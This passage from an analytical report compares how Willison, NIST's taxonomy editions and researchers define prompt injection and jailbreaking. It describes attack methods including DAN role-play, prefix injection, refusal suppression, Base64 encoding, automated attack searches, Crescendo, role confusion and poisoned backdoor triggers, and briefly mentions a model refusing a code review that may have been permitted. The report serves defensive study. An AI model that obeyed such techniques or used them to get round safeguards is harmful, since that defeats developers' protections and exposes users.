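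The same question affects tests of defences. *PIArena* (2026), an evaluation platform that still uses this vocabulary, describes one class of defence as aiming to ensure that the model can perform the target task even when its context contains an injected prompt. A model that performed both the target task and the injected one would fit that description. A useful test therefore has to check separately whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did.

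The definition also assumes that the boundary between instructions and data is already known. The boundary is obvious in the translation application, but less so when a user asks an agent to install a program by following its manual. The manual is outside material, yet the user wants the agent to follow the instructions in it. Identifying which of those instructions are injected requires knowing which steps the user would have accepted, and the formula does not contain that information.

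### The analogy with SQL injection

Willison took the word "injection" from SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is a language that programs use to send commands to databases. A website that looks up customers by name might insert whatever a customer types between quotation marks in a partly written SQL command, then send the completed command to the database. A malicious customer could type a quotation mark followed by a command to delete the table of users. The quotation mark ends the name early, so the database carries out the rest as a command.

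The programmer and the designer of the translation application made the same mistake of joining a trusted instruction to untrusted text, which lets an attacker turn data into an instruction. Hackaday's *What's Old Is New Again* (2022) introduced Willison's post by observing that many security exploits depend on this confusion of data with instructions.

Parameterised queries reliably prevent SQL injection. The programmer writes the command with a placeholder for the user's input and supplies the input separately. The database then treats the input only as a value, whatever it contains. In his first post on prompt injection, Willison hoped that language models might get something similar, with one input for instructions and another for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (Willison, 2022), he admitted that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had "no idea"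 how to beat the new attack reliably. By April 2023, he had added a note to the first post saying that his proposed solution was extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current architecture of language models.

This is because a database can look up a name by comparing its letters with those of other names, without using the name's meaning. A translation model has to respond to the meaning of the user's text, and it responds to the instruction through the same calculation. The text must be able to change the words of the translation but not whether the model translates at all, and nothing in the calculation enforces that limit.

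Correct quoting determines where a value begins and ends in SQL, but not in a prompt to a language model. Goodside suggested that applications using GPT-3 put the user's text in quotation marks, following a standard data format. Another programmer, Brian Mastenbrook, soon got around this with text that imitated the format and appeared to finish one translation and begin a new request. The model used the quotation marks only as further evidence of how the text was likely to continue.

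### The confused deputy

In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that comparing the two attacks had become dangerous. He reported that many web security specialists misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was conceptually similar to SQL injection, and he worried that they would then expect a similar fix.

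He does not dispute the shared cause. In his definition of prompt injection, developers combine their instructions with untrusted content and then treat the model's response as if a robust boundary separated the two. But he argues that a language model has no underlying distinction between data and instructions, because it only predicts the next token. Training a model to prioritise some text, or marking other text as data, imposes a distinction that the system itself lacks. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, and better defaults made them rare only after a decade of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build generative AI into most applications without accounting for prompt injection.

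In some places he says there is a good chance that developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection, but in another he says that the risk cannot be mitigated. The first claim has better support, because his argument is about how current models work and does not show that every future design must share the weakness.

David C prefers to call the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into using its privileges on that party's behalf. In the email example, the stranger has no right to read the office worker's mail, but her assistant does, and he gets it to use that right for him. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model will remain confusable, so designers should limit what it can do when someone deceives it.

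The idea of a confused deputy is a better guide than the SQL analogy to how much damage an attack can do, particularly an indirect one. An applicant who hides an instruction in a CV uses the recruiter's power to choose candidates. However, the idea fits some direct attacks poorly. A user who makes a translation application print a boast gains no power, since he could have typed the boast himself. Prompt leaking is an intermediate case, because the model can read text that its designer has kept from the user. All of these are prompt injections under Willison's criterion, the joining of trusted and untrusted text, so "confused deputy" cannot replace that criterion as the definition.

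It does lead to a different approach to design. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level, a rule that came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant could still summarise a stranger's email for the office worker, but it could not forward her private messages while doing so, because the stranger has no right to forward them.

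## Jailbreaking

Jailbreaking occurs when a user gets past a restriction that someone has placed on what a model may produce, whereas prompt injection depends on how an application joins text from different sources. People used the word "jailbreaking" for mobile phones long before they used it for chatbots.

### From phones to chatbots

Apple blocked iPhone owners from installing software it had not approved. Some owners bypassed this restriction, which they called jailbreaking. Its legality in the United States was doubtful because copyright law prohibits circumventing technology that controls access to protected works. Engadget's *Library of Congress adds DMCA exception for jailbreaking or rooting your phone* (2010) reported an exception for jailbreaking on 26 July 2010. The official rule, the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems*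 (2010), appeared the next day. HuffPost's *Copyright Office Rules in Favor of Fair Use and Consumer Freedom* explained that owners could now run other companies' applications even if Apple objected.

People began applying the word "jailbreaking" to chatbots within days of ChatGPT's release. Willison (2022) wrote in *A new AI game* on 4 December that OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than a week earlier. ChatGPT refused to help with crimes, and users immediately began looking for ways round the refusals. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day* collected the methods they had found by the end of the first day, including fiction, poems and play-acting. *Testing Ways to Bypass ChatGPT's Safety Features*, written almost a week after the release, tested a list of "jailbreaking methods" and found that some no longer worked.

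In the best-known method, users asked ChatGPT to play DAN, short for "do anything now", a character with no rules. A press report in the AI Incident Database traces the method to a Reddit post from December. Kotaku's *Oh No, ChatGPT AI Has Been Jailbroken To Be More Reckless* (2023) reproduces a conversation in which DAN gives the date as 14 December 2022, though ChatGPT had no way of knowing the date. Vice compared this use of ChatGPT to jailbreaking an iPhone, and Fortune (2023) called the term an homage to phone jailbreaking.

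Unlike jailbreaking a phone, which makes a lasting change to the device's software, jailbreaking ChatGPT does not change the model. The model will still refuse the next person who makes the same request.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives a testable definition of a jailbreak attack. Let *P* be a request for something that a model's developers trained it to avoid. In a jailbreak attack, the user sends an altered prompt, *P′*, to get an on-topic answer to *P*. The paper's mildest example of *P* is a question about what tools a person needs to cut down a stop sign. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 both refused the plain question and answered altered versions of it.

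Wei and colleagues also sent every request unaltered as a control, and the models refused nearly all of them. Without that control, a tester could mistake a gap in the safety training for a successful attack, because the model might have answered the unaltered request too.

A jailbreak also differs from evasion, in which the attacker wants the model to make a mistake, because the answer to a forbidden question may be correct. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic response as a success for the attacker, without checking whether it was correct. This is a fair way to measure whether a restriction held, but it gives little information about how dangerous the answers were.

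The attacker also does not have to replace anyone else's task. The person asking about the stop sign is the only one making a request, whereas the applicant in the CV example displaced the hiring manager's instruction with their own.

### Why safety training fails

Wei and colleagues proposed two causes, which NIST adopted in the 2025 edition. They called the first "competing objectives". Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to be safe, and a user can write a prompt that makes these aims conflict. The conflict is part of the training procedure. In outline, the final step that OpenAI used for InstructGPT adjusts the model to raise this score:

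score = reward for preferred answers − *β* × drift from the earlier model + *γ* × accuracy on pre-training text

*β* and *γ* are the weights of the second and third terms. Training for safety affects the first term, while the other two keep the model close to what it was before. Wei and colleagues argue that a larger model or more data will not remove this trade-off, because it comes from the score itself.

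Prefix injection is a jailbreak in which the user asks the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The request looks harmless, so the model complies. Text that opens this way rarely continues with a refusal, so the model's training on ordinary text then makes it more likely to answer. In a related attack, refusal suppression, the user forbids words and phrases common in refusals.

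Wei and colleagues altered the wording of the attacks to check that it mattered. On a set of 32 harmful requests, GPT-4 gave forbidden answers to about seven when the injected phrase expressed agreement, but only two when it was "Hello!" Refusal suppression worked on eight requests, but on none when they reversed its rules. These differences fit the explanation, although the numbers are small and prefix injection alone never worked on Claude v1.3.

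Anthropic's programming interface once let developers write the start of the model's reply themselves instead of asking the model to begin that way (Willison, 2026). Anthropic reported in 2025 that attacks using this were sometimes effective, and later removed the feature, beginning with its 4.6 models.

The second cause is "mismatched generalization". Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can process requests in formats that its safety training didn't include. One such format is Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 probably learned to decode Base64 from internet text, but its safety training probably contained few or no harmful requests in that format. It gave forbidden answers to about a third of the 32 requests when both the request and the reply were in Base64.

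GPT-3.5 Turbo, a smaller model, mostly failed to interpret the same encoded requests, which protected it. Wei and colleagues concluded that greater ability can create new weaknesses, and that safety mechanisms need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. But role-play attacks worked better on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4.

The two causes often operate together. GPT-4 answered about three of the 32 requests when only the request was in Base64, and about two when only the reply was. Encoding both was much more effective than encoding either alone. Wei and colleagues suggest that an encoded reply also hides the usual opening of a refusal from the model, much as prefix injection replaces it. Their most effective attacks combined several methods of both kinds.

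They could test their explanation only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic did not disclose how they had trained the models. It remains the usual explanation, but researchers have not settled the matter. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls it a "prominent hypothesis" and says the reasons for failure are insufficiently understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist one at a time. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) starts from the idea that a model's tendency to continue text coherently conflicts with its tendency to refuse, and looks inside models for the components responsible. This idea is close to the first cause, but researchers can examine it directly in a model whose parameters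 they have.

### Three ways to find a jailbreak

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues sort jailbreaking techniques into three categories. One of these, manual methods, includes role-play, encoding, and translation into a language that the safety training barely covered.

In an optimisation-based attack, a program searches for a prompt that will jailbreak the model. The attacker chooses a numerical measure of success, such as how likely the model is to begin its reply by agreeing, and the program changes the prompt little by little to raise that number. The fastest methods use the model's parameters to calculate which changes will help, while slower ones try random changes or use a substitute model. Some of the resulting strings work with many requests, and some also work on other models, so an attacker can use a freely downloadable model to prepare an attack on a company's private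 model. Willison tried a published string of this kind on ChatGPT in July 2023, and it worked.

The third family uses other models to attack the target. One model writes attacks, and another judges whether the target's replies are harmful. The attacking model uses these judgments to improve its next attempt. The process requires only query access to the models and no human help once it is running. Vassilev and colleagues also include an attack called Crescendo in this family, in which the user begins with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden subject over several turns. People first carried out Crescendo by hand, and researchers later automated it.

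These families describe how an attacker finds a prompt, and the two causes explain why it works. The 2025 edition does not fully separate the two, because it uses the causes to subdivide only the manual methods. A program that searches for prompts that make the model begin its reply by agreeing probably exploits competing objectives too.

### Whose restriction counts

Besides safety training and rules in the system prompt, a chatbot may have a usage policy that lists what customers must not do, and a separate program that checks its inputs and outputs.

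Wei and colleagues consider only behaviours that a model was trained to avoid. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) also defines jailbreaking narrowly, as making a model violate its "safety and ethical constraints". NIST's 2025 definition refers to restrictions on model outputs in general.

| Restriction | Example | Covered by the definition in *Jailbroken*? | Covered by NIST's 2025 definition? |
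|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | A model refuses to explain how to commit a crime | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | A furniture shop's chatbot may discuss only furniture | No | Yes |
| Separate filter | A second model cuts off a dangerous answer | Not by itself | Probably |
| Usage policy alone | The terms forbid a use, but nothing prevents it | No | Probably not |

In practice, the two definitions differ most over restrictions set in the system prompt. Willison reproduces the system prompt that OpenAI gave Operator, an agent for using websites, in January 2025. It told the model to refuse tasks that could facilitate violence or fraud, but also tasks related to song lyrics, alcohol and gambling. A user who tricked Operator into ordering wine would have jailbroken it by NIST's definition, but by the narrow definition only if OpenAI had also trained the model to refuse such orders.

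NIST's wording is not entirely consistent. Vassilev and colleagues write that jailbreakers may defeat defences created by a "developer or deployer" against "harmful or undesirable output", which would include the furniture shop's rule. But when they discuss manual methods, they describe the aim as defeating a model-level safety defence, and the shop's rule has little to do with safety. The broader reading seems right, because they list system prompts among the technical restrictions that an attacker may circumvent in misuse enablement.

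The definition of jailbreaking is harder to apply when a filter restricts the output. In February 2025, Anthropic described classifiers that check a model's answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through. A user who gets the full answer past such a filter has defeated a restriction on output, even if the model never refused, so it makes sense to consider what the whole system would have allowed.

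A usage policy does not by itself change a model's output. Developers usually try to train their models to follow the policy, but never succeed exactly. A model may refuse a request that the policy allows, and a user who gets an answer by rewording that request has bypassed a restriction without breaking any rule.

This mismatch was central to a dispute in June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for everyone in response. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had read the government's report, said the model refused when researchers gave it insecure code and asked for a security review, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". She said they then took further manual steps to turn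 the results into scripts for testing the repairs.

Moussouris said the model was working as intended, because defenders need to repair code. Anthropic called the method "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The second request circumvented the restriction if the restriction was on finding flaws in code, but a request for repairs may not have done so if the restriction was on helping attackers. NIST's definition requires only that the user intend to circumvent a restriction, and rewording a request after a refusal suggests that intent. But applying the definition still requires knowing what the restriction was.

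### Fine-tuning and planted backdoors

An attacker who can fine-tune a model can remove its refusals and then ask for what they want in plain words. NIST calls this fine-tuning circumvention and distinguishes it from jailbreaking because it requires control of the model, while jailbreaking requires only query access.

Fine-tuning circumvention also has a lasting result, as jailbreaking an iPhone does. Someone who downloads and retrains a model keeps the altered copy whatever the developer does. Someone who jailbreaks a model has to include the attack in each new conversation, and the developer may block it with an update. Fine-tuning circumvention is therefore more like iPhone jailbreaking than the attack on models that is called jailbreaking.

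A backdoor can involve both poisoning and jailbreaking. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker could poison the training data, including the human feedback that developers use for safety training, so that a certain word or phrase later acts as a universal jailbreak. Planting this trigger is poisoning, and using it to get a forbidden answer fits the definition of a jailbreak because the user is using a prompt to get around a restriction intentionally.

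The person who planted the backdoor and the user who triggers it may be different people, and an investigator would need to look for both. A backdoor also doesn't depend on either of the two causes of failure. The model answers because someone trained it to respond to the trigger, so broader safety training may not help unless it happens to remove the link between the trigger and the response.

### Jailbreaking a bare model

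Users can jailbreak a model that has no system prompt. Wei and colleagues tested Claude v1.3 without one, and at least one of their attacks succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests. They gave GPT-4 only the generic instruction "You are a helpful assistant", which forbade nothing.

A user can jailbreak a model even when no application designer has given it instructions, because safety training changes the model's parameters. The tendency to refuse is therefore present before the user types anything, and no one has to restate it in the context. A user who overcomes it defeats a restriction set by the developer without overriding any application designer's instructions.

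By NIST's 2025 definitions, the attack on Claude v1.3 is a direct prompting attack and a jailbreak, but not a prompt injection, because it doesn't exploit the joining of untrusted text to a more trusted party's prompt. The classification is the same under Willison's criterion. But in the furniture shop example, the rule is in the system prompt, so a customer who gets round it by adding his own instructions carries out both a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

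The mechanisms behind jailbreaking and prompt injection may overlap more than their definitions suggest. Willison describes 2026 research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models identify the source of text partly by its style. A user can write a passage that resembles the model's private reasoning and states that the rules allow the request. Some models then act on the passage as if it were their own reasoning. When the researchers rewrote such passages in a different style but kept the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61 to 10 per cent.

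Ye and colleagues call this "role confusion" and consider it a central difficulty in defending against prompt injection. But the user in this example wants a forbidden answer, and the attack doesn't seem to depend on any instruction from an application designer. On a bare model, it would be a jailbreak that works by presenting untrusted text as trusted, with no trusted prompt to combine it with.

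## How NIST redefined jailbreak and prompt injection between 2024 and 2025

The March 2023 draft of the NIST report defined prompt injection as roughly what people now call jailbreaking. The 2024 edition made jailbreaking a kind of prompt injection. The 2025 edition defines the two terms separately, although a single attack can still meet both definitions.

### The March 2023 draft

Oprea and Vassilev discussed prompt injection near the end of the draft, in a short passage on chatbots. They wrote that attackers had traditionally tried to change a chatbot's behaviour by overwhelming it with toxic input, and that "prompt injections" had recently emerged as another effective way to make it behave badly. They thought two training methods might make chatbots more resistant: having people attack the system during training, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model on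 people's preferences between answers.

The draft's glossary defined "prompt injections" as malicious text instructions that cause a generative system "to generate text on a topic prohibited by the designers of the system". It had no entry for "jailbreak".

This definition fits the user who gets forbidden advice from a public chatbot, but not Goodside's translation example, because nobody had prohibited the boast that GPT-3 printed. It doesn't fit the email attack either, because the damage comes from forwarding private mail, not from writing about a forbidden topic. Six months earlier, Willison had explained prompt injection as a fault in the way applications join text, and Greshake and colleagues had described the indirect form in February. The draft's definition mentions neither joined text nor an attacker other than the user.

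### Prompt injection in the 2024 edition

By January 2024, the NIST taxonomy had separate sections on direct and indirect prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues defined direct prompt injection as text that a user injects to change how a large language model behaves. Taken literally, this definition includes ordinary use, since a user who asks a chatbot to answer in Spanish also intends to change its behaviour. The word "injects" presumably limits the definition to hostile text, but that makes the definition circular, because "injection" is the term being defined.

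The glossary added two more definitions, which conflict. It defines "prompt injection" as a hacker entering a prompt meant to let the user perform "unintended or unauthorized actions". For "prompt injections", it kept the wording of the 2023 draft, which required the attack to produce text on a prohibited topic. Goodside's boast meets only the singular definition, because the application's designer intended a translation and the boast was not on a prohibited topic.

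The duplicate glossary entry probably came from combining old and new text rather than from a decision to recognise two meanings. The plural entry refers to the page in the 2024 edition's closing discussion that kept the draft's remark about chatbots and "prompt injections". The singular entry refers to a page in the new part on generative AI, which lists what attackers can do.

Neither entry covered the email attack well, because the stranger never types a prompt into the assistant. A separate entry covered such attacks as indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker "relies on an LLM ingesting a prompt injection attack indirectly", for example from a web page or through a plugin. This definition makes the route clear, but it depends on the term "prompt injection attack", for which the glossary gave two definitions.

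### Jailbreak as a kind of prompt injection

In the 2024 glossary, a jailbreak "employs prompt injection to specifically circumvent the safety and moderation features" that a model's creators have given it. Vassilev and colleagues define it slightly differently in the section on direct prompt injection, where "jailbreak" is another name for a direct prompt injection whose purpose is abuse, the broad goal that NIST later replaced with misuse enablement. In a third passage, on system prompts, a jailbreak overrides the instructions at the start of the model's context, along with other safeguards.

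These wordings disagree in some cases. If a customer gets a love poem out of the furniture shop's chatbot, which the shop limits to furniture, he has jailbroken it according to the passage on system prompts, but not according to the glossary, because the shop didn't create the model. An attack on an assistant by a stranger through a web page could also count as a jailbreak under the glossary definition, which doesn't specify the form of prompt injection, but not under the section on direct prompt injection, which uses the word only for attacks by users.

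Vassilev and colleagues also explained jailbreak techniques in terms of one instruction overriding another. They took the term "competing objectives" from Wei and colleagues, who used it for conflicts between a model's training goals, such as following instructions and being safe. In the 2024 edition, the conflict is instead between the attacker's added instructions and those "originally provided by the author". This describes an attack on a system prompt, but it doesn't account for jailbreaks of a model with no system prompt, which Wei and colleagues had already carried out.

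The 2024 account of encoded requests has a similar problem, because a model has to understand a request to answer it usefully. Vassilev and colleagues wrote that Base64 makes the input unrecognisable to "standard recognition algorithms", and that translating a request may leave the model unable to understand it fully. Base64 attacks mostly failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo because the model could not understand the encoded requests.

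### Willison's objection

On 6 January 2024, two days after NIST published the report, Willison wrote on his blog that it gave prompt injection "two whole sections". The one on direct prompt injection also covered jailbreaking, which he said NIST had misclassified as a subset of prompt injection. He also quoted the report's conclusion that no foolproof defence against adversarial prompting existed.

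The note contains no argument for this point, but the point follows from his criterion of joined text. A user can jailbreak a bare model, where no application has joined any text, so not all jailbreaks are prompt injections.

The classification was correct, however, under NIST's 2024 definition of direct prompt injection, which covered any hostile text from a user and so included jailbreaks. Willison's complaint was therefore about the definition of prompt injection. A definition that broad covers almost everything a hostile user might type, which makes the term nearly useless for identifying a particular weakness.

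### The 2025 definitions

In the 2025 edition, Vassilev and colleagues introduced the term "direct prompting attack" for the broad class and gave "prompt injection" a narrower meaning.

| Term or question | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting attack | Not used | An attack by the system's primary user through query access |
| Prompt injection | Two entries: a prompt that allows "unintended or unauthorized actions", and malicious instructions that produce text on a prohibited topic | An attack that exploits "the concatenation of untrusted input with a prompt constructed by a higher-trust party" |
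| Direct prompt injection | Text from a user who intends to alter the model's behaviour | A direct prompting attack that exploits prompt injection |
| Indirect prompt injection | An injection that the model takes in from a web page, document or similar source | A prompt injection through resource control |
| Jailbreak | An attack that uses prompt injection to get round safety and moderation features | A direct prompting attack "intended to circumvent restrictions placed on model outputs" |
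| Is every jailbreak a prompt injection? | Yes | No |
| Goals listed for attacks by users | Abuse and privacy | Misuse, privacy and integrity |
| Goals listed for indirect prompt injection | Availability, integrity, privacy and abuse | Availability, integrity and privacy, with room for others |

"Concatenation" means joining end to end. The phrase "higher-trust party" makes trust relative, so one definition covers both forms of prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues give the application designer only as an example of such a party, so the office worker can be the higher-trust party in the email attack.

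The change is clearest in the passage on system prompts. In 2024, NIST called an attack that overrides a system prompt a jailbreak. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues called it a prompt injection, because it exploits the way the application adds the user's text to the prompt. They defined jailbreaking by the attacker's goal instead.

The 2025 edition also corrects the explanation of jailbreaking techniques. It describes competing objectives as cases where a model's capabilities conflict with its safety goals, which is much closer to what Wei and colleagues meant. Encoded requests work because the model can understand them but its safety training may not have covered them. The 2024 edition said that attackers forbid long words or impose a casual style to make answers less sophisticated or accurate. The 2025 edition gives the better reason that models usually word their refusals professionally,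 so a ban on professional language makes a refusal less likely. These explanations apply whether or not the model has a system prompt.

### The definitions as sets

The 2025 glossary can be written as relations between four sets of attacks. Let *D* be direct prompting attacks, *P* prompt injections, *I* indirect prompt injections and *J* jailbreaks. Then:

- direct prompt injections = *D* ∩ *P*
- *J* ⊂ *D*
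- *I* ⊂ *P*
- *I* ∩ *D* = ∅

The symbol ∩ means the overlap of two sets, ⊂ means that everything in the first set is also in the second, and ∅ is the empty set. A direct prompt injection therefore belongs to both *D* and *P*. Every jailbreak is a direct prompting attack, every indirect prompt injection is a prompt injection, and no attack is both an indirect prompt injection and a direct prompting attack.

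Under the glossary's definitions, whether a jailbreak is also a prompt injection depends on the attack. The second and fourth relations imply that an indirect prompt injection can never be a jailbreak, because every jailbreak has to come from the primary user.

Some familiar cases show how the classification has changed since the first draft.

| Attack | March 2023 draft | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
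|---|---|---|---|
| A user talks a model with no system prompt into giving forbidden advice | Prompt injection | Direct prompt injection and jailbreak | Jailbreak, but not prompt injection |
| A user makes a translation application print a boast | Not prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompt injection |
| A customer adds instructions that get a love poem from the furniture shop's chatbot | Prompt injection | Direct prompt injection, and a jailbreak by some of the wordings | Direct prompt injection and jailbreak |
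| A user gets a bare model to repeat personal data from its training, which nothing forbids it to do | Not prompt injection | Direct prompt injection | Direct prompting attack only |
| A stranger's email makes an assistant forward private mail | Not prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection | Indirect prompt injection |

Research on extracting training data shows why the broad term is useful. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, various opening words and then worked out which of its continuations came from the training data. The attackers had no designer's prompt to exploit and no refusal to overcome. In 2024, NIST classed this research as direct prompt injection, but "direct prompting attack" is more accurate because the attackers injected nothing.

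Direct prompt injection, the broader term, also covers attacks on agents. Vassilev and colleagues added integrity to the goals of hostile users because a user may be able to manipulate the tools that an agent calls. For example, a user might get the agent to run their own database commands on the operator's system. This is a direct prompt injection if the user does it by overriding the designer's instructions. It need not be a jailbreak, because the user may care about what the agent does rather than any restriction on what it writes.

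The glossary doesn't define "primary user," although the taxonomy's structure depends on the term. Its meaning is clear enough for a private chatbot, but for the recruitment startup's Twitter bot, the primary user could be the startup that ran it or any member of the public who tweeted at it. If it is the startup, a hostile tweet isn't a direct prompting attack, and calling it indirect would mean treating the tweet as an outside resource that the model reads.

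### The resemblance to Willison's definition

NIST's 2025 definition of prompt injection is close to the one Willison had been using since September 2022. Both depend on trusted and untrusted text being joined, and neither mentions harmful content. Willison described a prompt written by the application's developer, whereas NIST's definition covers a prompt written by any higher-trust party.

The resemblance doesn't establish that NIST took the definition from him. The glossary entry has no citation, and Vassilev and colleagues thank, but don't name, the people and organisations who commented on their draft. The idea was widely available by then. Liu and colleagues, for instance, had built their formal definition on a trusted instruction joined to data that an attacker could alter. Two authors had joined since the previous edition, and either could have prompted the change.

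### How much the two terms overlap

The 2025 edition describes direct prompt injection in two ways, and its overlap with jailbreaking is larger under one than the other. Under the glossary definition, the attack must exploit the joining of the user's text to a more trusted prompt. In the section on direct prompting attacks, Vassilev and colleagues describe it more broadly, as an attack in which the main user's instructions are "appended to higher-trust instructions", such as a system prompt. Under this description, the attack doesn't have to depend on the texts being joined.

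Most commercial chatbots have a system prompt, so nearly every jailbreak of one is also a direct prompt injection under the section's wording. The exceptions are jailbreaks of models that have no system prompt. The glossary's wording, however, excludes many jailbreaks of commercial chatbots from prompt injection.

The section's wording and the glossary definition classify the Base64 requests that Wei and colleagues sent to GPT-4 differently. The requests came after a generic system prompt, so the section's wording makes them a direct prompt injection. Under the glossary definition, they are a jailbreak and not a prompt injection, because the encoding bypassed the model's safety training and the system prompt contained nothing for the attack to override.

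The glossary's version is more useful because it identifies the weakness that let the attack succeed, but it is harder to apply because someone has to work out what that weakness was. A tester could begin by removing the system prompt and sending the request again without the trick. If the furniture shop's chatbot then writes the love poem, the restriction was in the system prompt, and the customer had to override the shop's instructions to get round it. If the model still refuses, the restriction probably comes from its training. This test won't separate the two when both the training and the system prompt forbid the request.

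### Old terms in the 2025 edition

Vassilev and colleagues didn't use the new definitions throughout the report. The section "Direct Prompting Attacks and Mitigations" has the identifier NISTAML.018, which the index labels "Prompt Injection". This label leaves out indirect prompt injection, which the glossary's definition includes but the index lists separately. It is also broader than direct prompt injection, because the section covers jailbreaks and other attacks that involve no joined text.

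The index has no entry for jailbreaking. Its only entry under misuse, the goal most closely connected with jailbreaking, is "Prompt Injection". A tester who gets forbidden advice from a bare model and looks up the attack in the index would therefore record it as prompt injection, although it doesn't fit the glossary's definition. Fine-tuning circumvention is also missing under misuse, even though the text describes it as a way to remove a model's refusals.

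The main diagram of attacks on generative systems uses the new terms in its 2025 version. The 2024 version included "Prompt Injection" four times in its labels and had no label for jailbreaking. The 2025 version uses "Direct Prompting Attack" instead and adds a label for jailbreaking, which Vassilev and colleagues describe in the text as a specific kind of direct prompting attack. It also has a label for fine-tuning circumvention.

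The old names in the 2025 index were probably taken from the 2024 diagram and not updated when the definitions changed. "Prompt Injection", "Training Data Attacks" and "Data Extraction" are labels in that diagram and entries in the index, but none is a label in the 2025 diagram.

The diagram and the index also seem inconsistent about misuse. The 2025 diagram has four attacker goals and four labels for indirect prompt injection, one of which appears to belong to misuse. The index lists indirect prompt injection only under availability, integrity and privacy. In the text, Vassilev and colleagues write that it can serve "at least three" kinds of goal, which allows for misuse but doesn't mention it.

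The pages on defences against direct prompting attacks mostly call those attacks "direct prompt injection". For example, Vassilev and colleagues write that safety training can make it harder to reach a model's harmful capabilities "through direct prompt injection". They use the same term when they discuss removing dangerous material from the training data and trying to make a model unlearn it. These measures aim to stop a model from giving harmful answers, whether or not an application has joined separate pieces of text, so in the new terminology they are mainly defences against jailbreaks.

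The same list includes measures that concern joined text, such as wrapping the user's input in tags to separate it from the system's instructions. A reader who relies on the glossary would take the whole list as advice about prompt injection. Vassilev and colleagues also describe the same evidence in different terms. In the section on attack techniques, they cite three studies to show that models remain vulnerable to many direct prompting attacks. A few pages later, they cite two of those studies to show that models remain highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection.

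Vassilev and colleagues also list jailbreaking in the section on indirect prompt injection, as a technique that lets an attacker put his own instructions "in place of the model's system prompt", even though a third party cannot carry out a jailbreak according to their glossary. The passage gives jailbreaking the function that the new definition gives to prompt injection, so it looks left over from 2024. Similarly, their passage on system prompts says an attacker could "inject a jailbreak" to override one.

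One way to reconcile these passages with the glossary is to read "jailbreak" as the name of a piece of text. A user can write text that gets past a model's refusals, and a stranger can copy it into a web page. People use the word this way, and Vassilev and colleagues note that the techniques for direct and indirect attacks are similar. But the glossary defines a jailbreak only as an attack, so its only term for a third party's attempt to get restricted output from someone else's assistant is the general "indirect prompt injection".

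A smaller diagram of how a company might connect a language model to its data and applications has the label "Prompt Injection/Jailbreaking". The examples beside it are role-play and token smuggling (splitting sensitive words into pieces), which are both jailbreaking techniques in the text. The slash suggests that the terms are interchangeable, an impression the new glossary should prevent.

### The error notice for page x

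The June 2025 notice on NIST's page for the edition gives only the location of the error, page x, and refers readers to a list of potential updates. Page x contains the index of attacks on predictive AI and the start of the index for generative AI, including the first "Prompt Injection" entry. The error could be anywhere on that page, so the notice isn't evidence that NIST considers that entry's name a mistake.

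Correcting page x alone would not be enough, because the other three "Prompt Injection" entries, including the one under misuse, are on page xi. The pages on defences and the passage on jailbreaking through indirect injection come much later.

### How far the revision goes

The 2025 glossary resolves Willison's objection because a jailbreak no longer has to be a prompt injection, and an attack can be either or both. The index, however, still lists jailbreaks under prompt injection, which is much the same classification that he criticised in 2024.

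Where the glossary conflicts with other passages, the glossary is the better guide. Its entries are consistent with one another, and the main diagram follows them. The conflicting passages mostly repeat the previous edition's wording, so they look like incomplete editing rather than a competing view. Testers who need the identifiers can still use NISTAML.018 if they also write "jailbreak", "direct prompt injection" or both beside it.

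NIST could remove most of the inconsistencies without changing a definition. It could rename the index entry to "Direct Prompting Attack", add jailbreaking under misuse, and use the same broad term on the defence pages. It could also add a few words to the section on direct prompting attacks to clarify that a direct prompt injection must exploit the joining of the texts. To fix the passage on planted jailbreaks, NIST would have to choose between renaming the technique and accepting that people other than the primary user can carry out a jailbreak.

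## How other standards, laws and AI companies use the same terms

Under NIST's 2025 glossary, an attack can be a jailbreak, a prompt injection or both. OWASP, which publishes a widely used list of AI security risks, still treats every jailbreak as a prompt injection. MITRE, which keeps a catalogue of attack techniques, has separate entries for the two terms, but they overlap heavily. The EU's main law on AI security does not name either attack.

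### OWASP: jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, ranks the main risks in products built on large language models (LLMs) in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. The list has no legal force, but Respan (2026), a company that sells AI testing tools, writes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline. Prompt injection has ranked first, as LLM01, in all three editions, but OWASP has changed what it means by jailbreaking.

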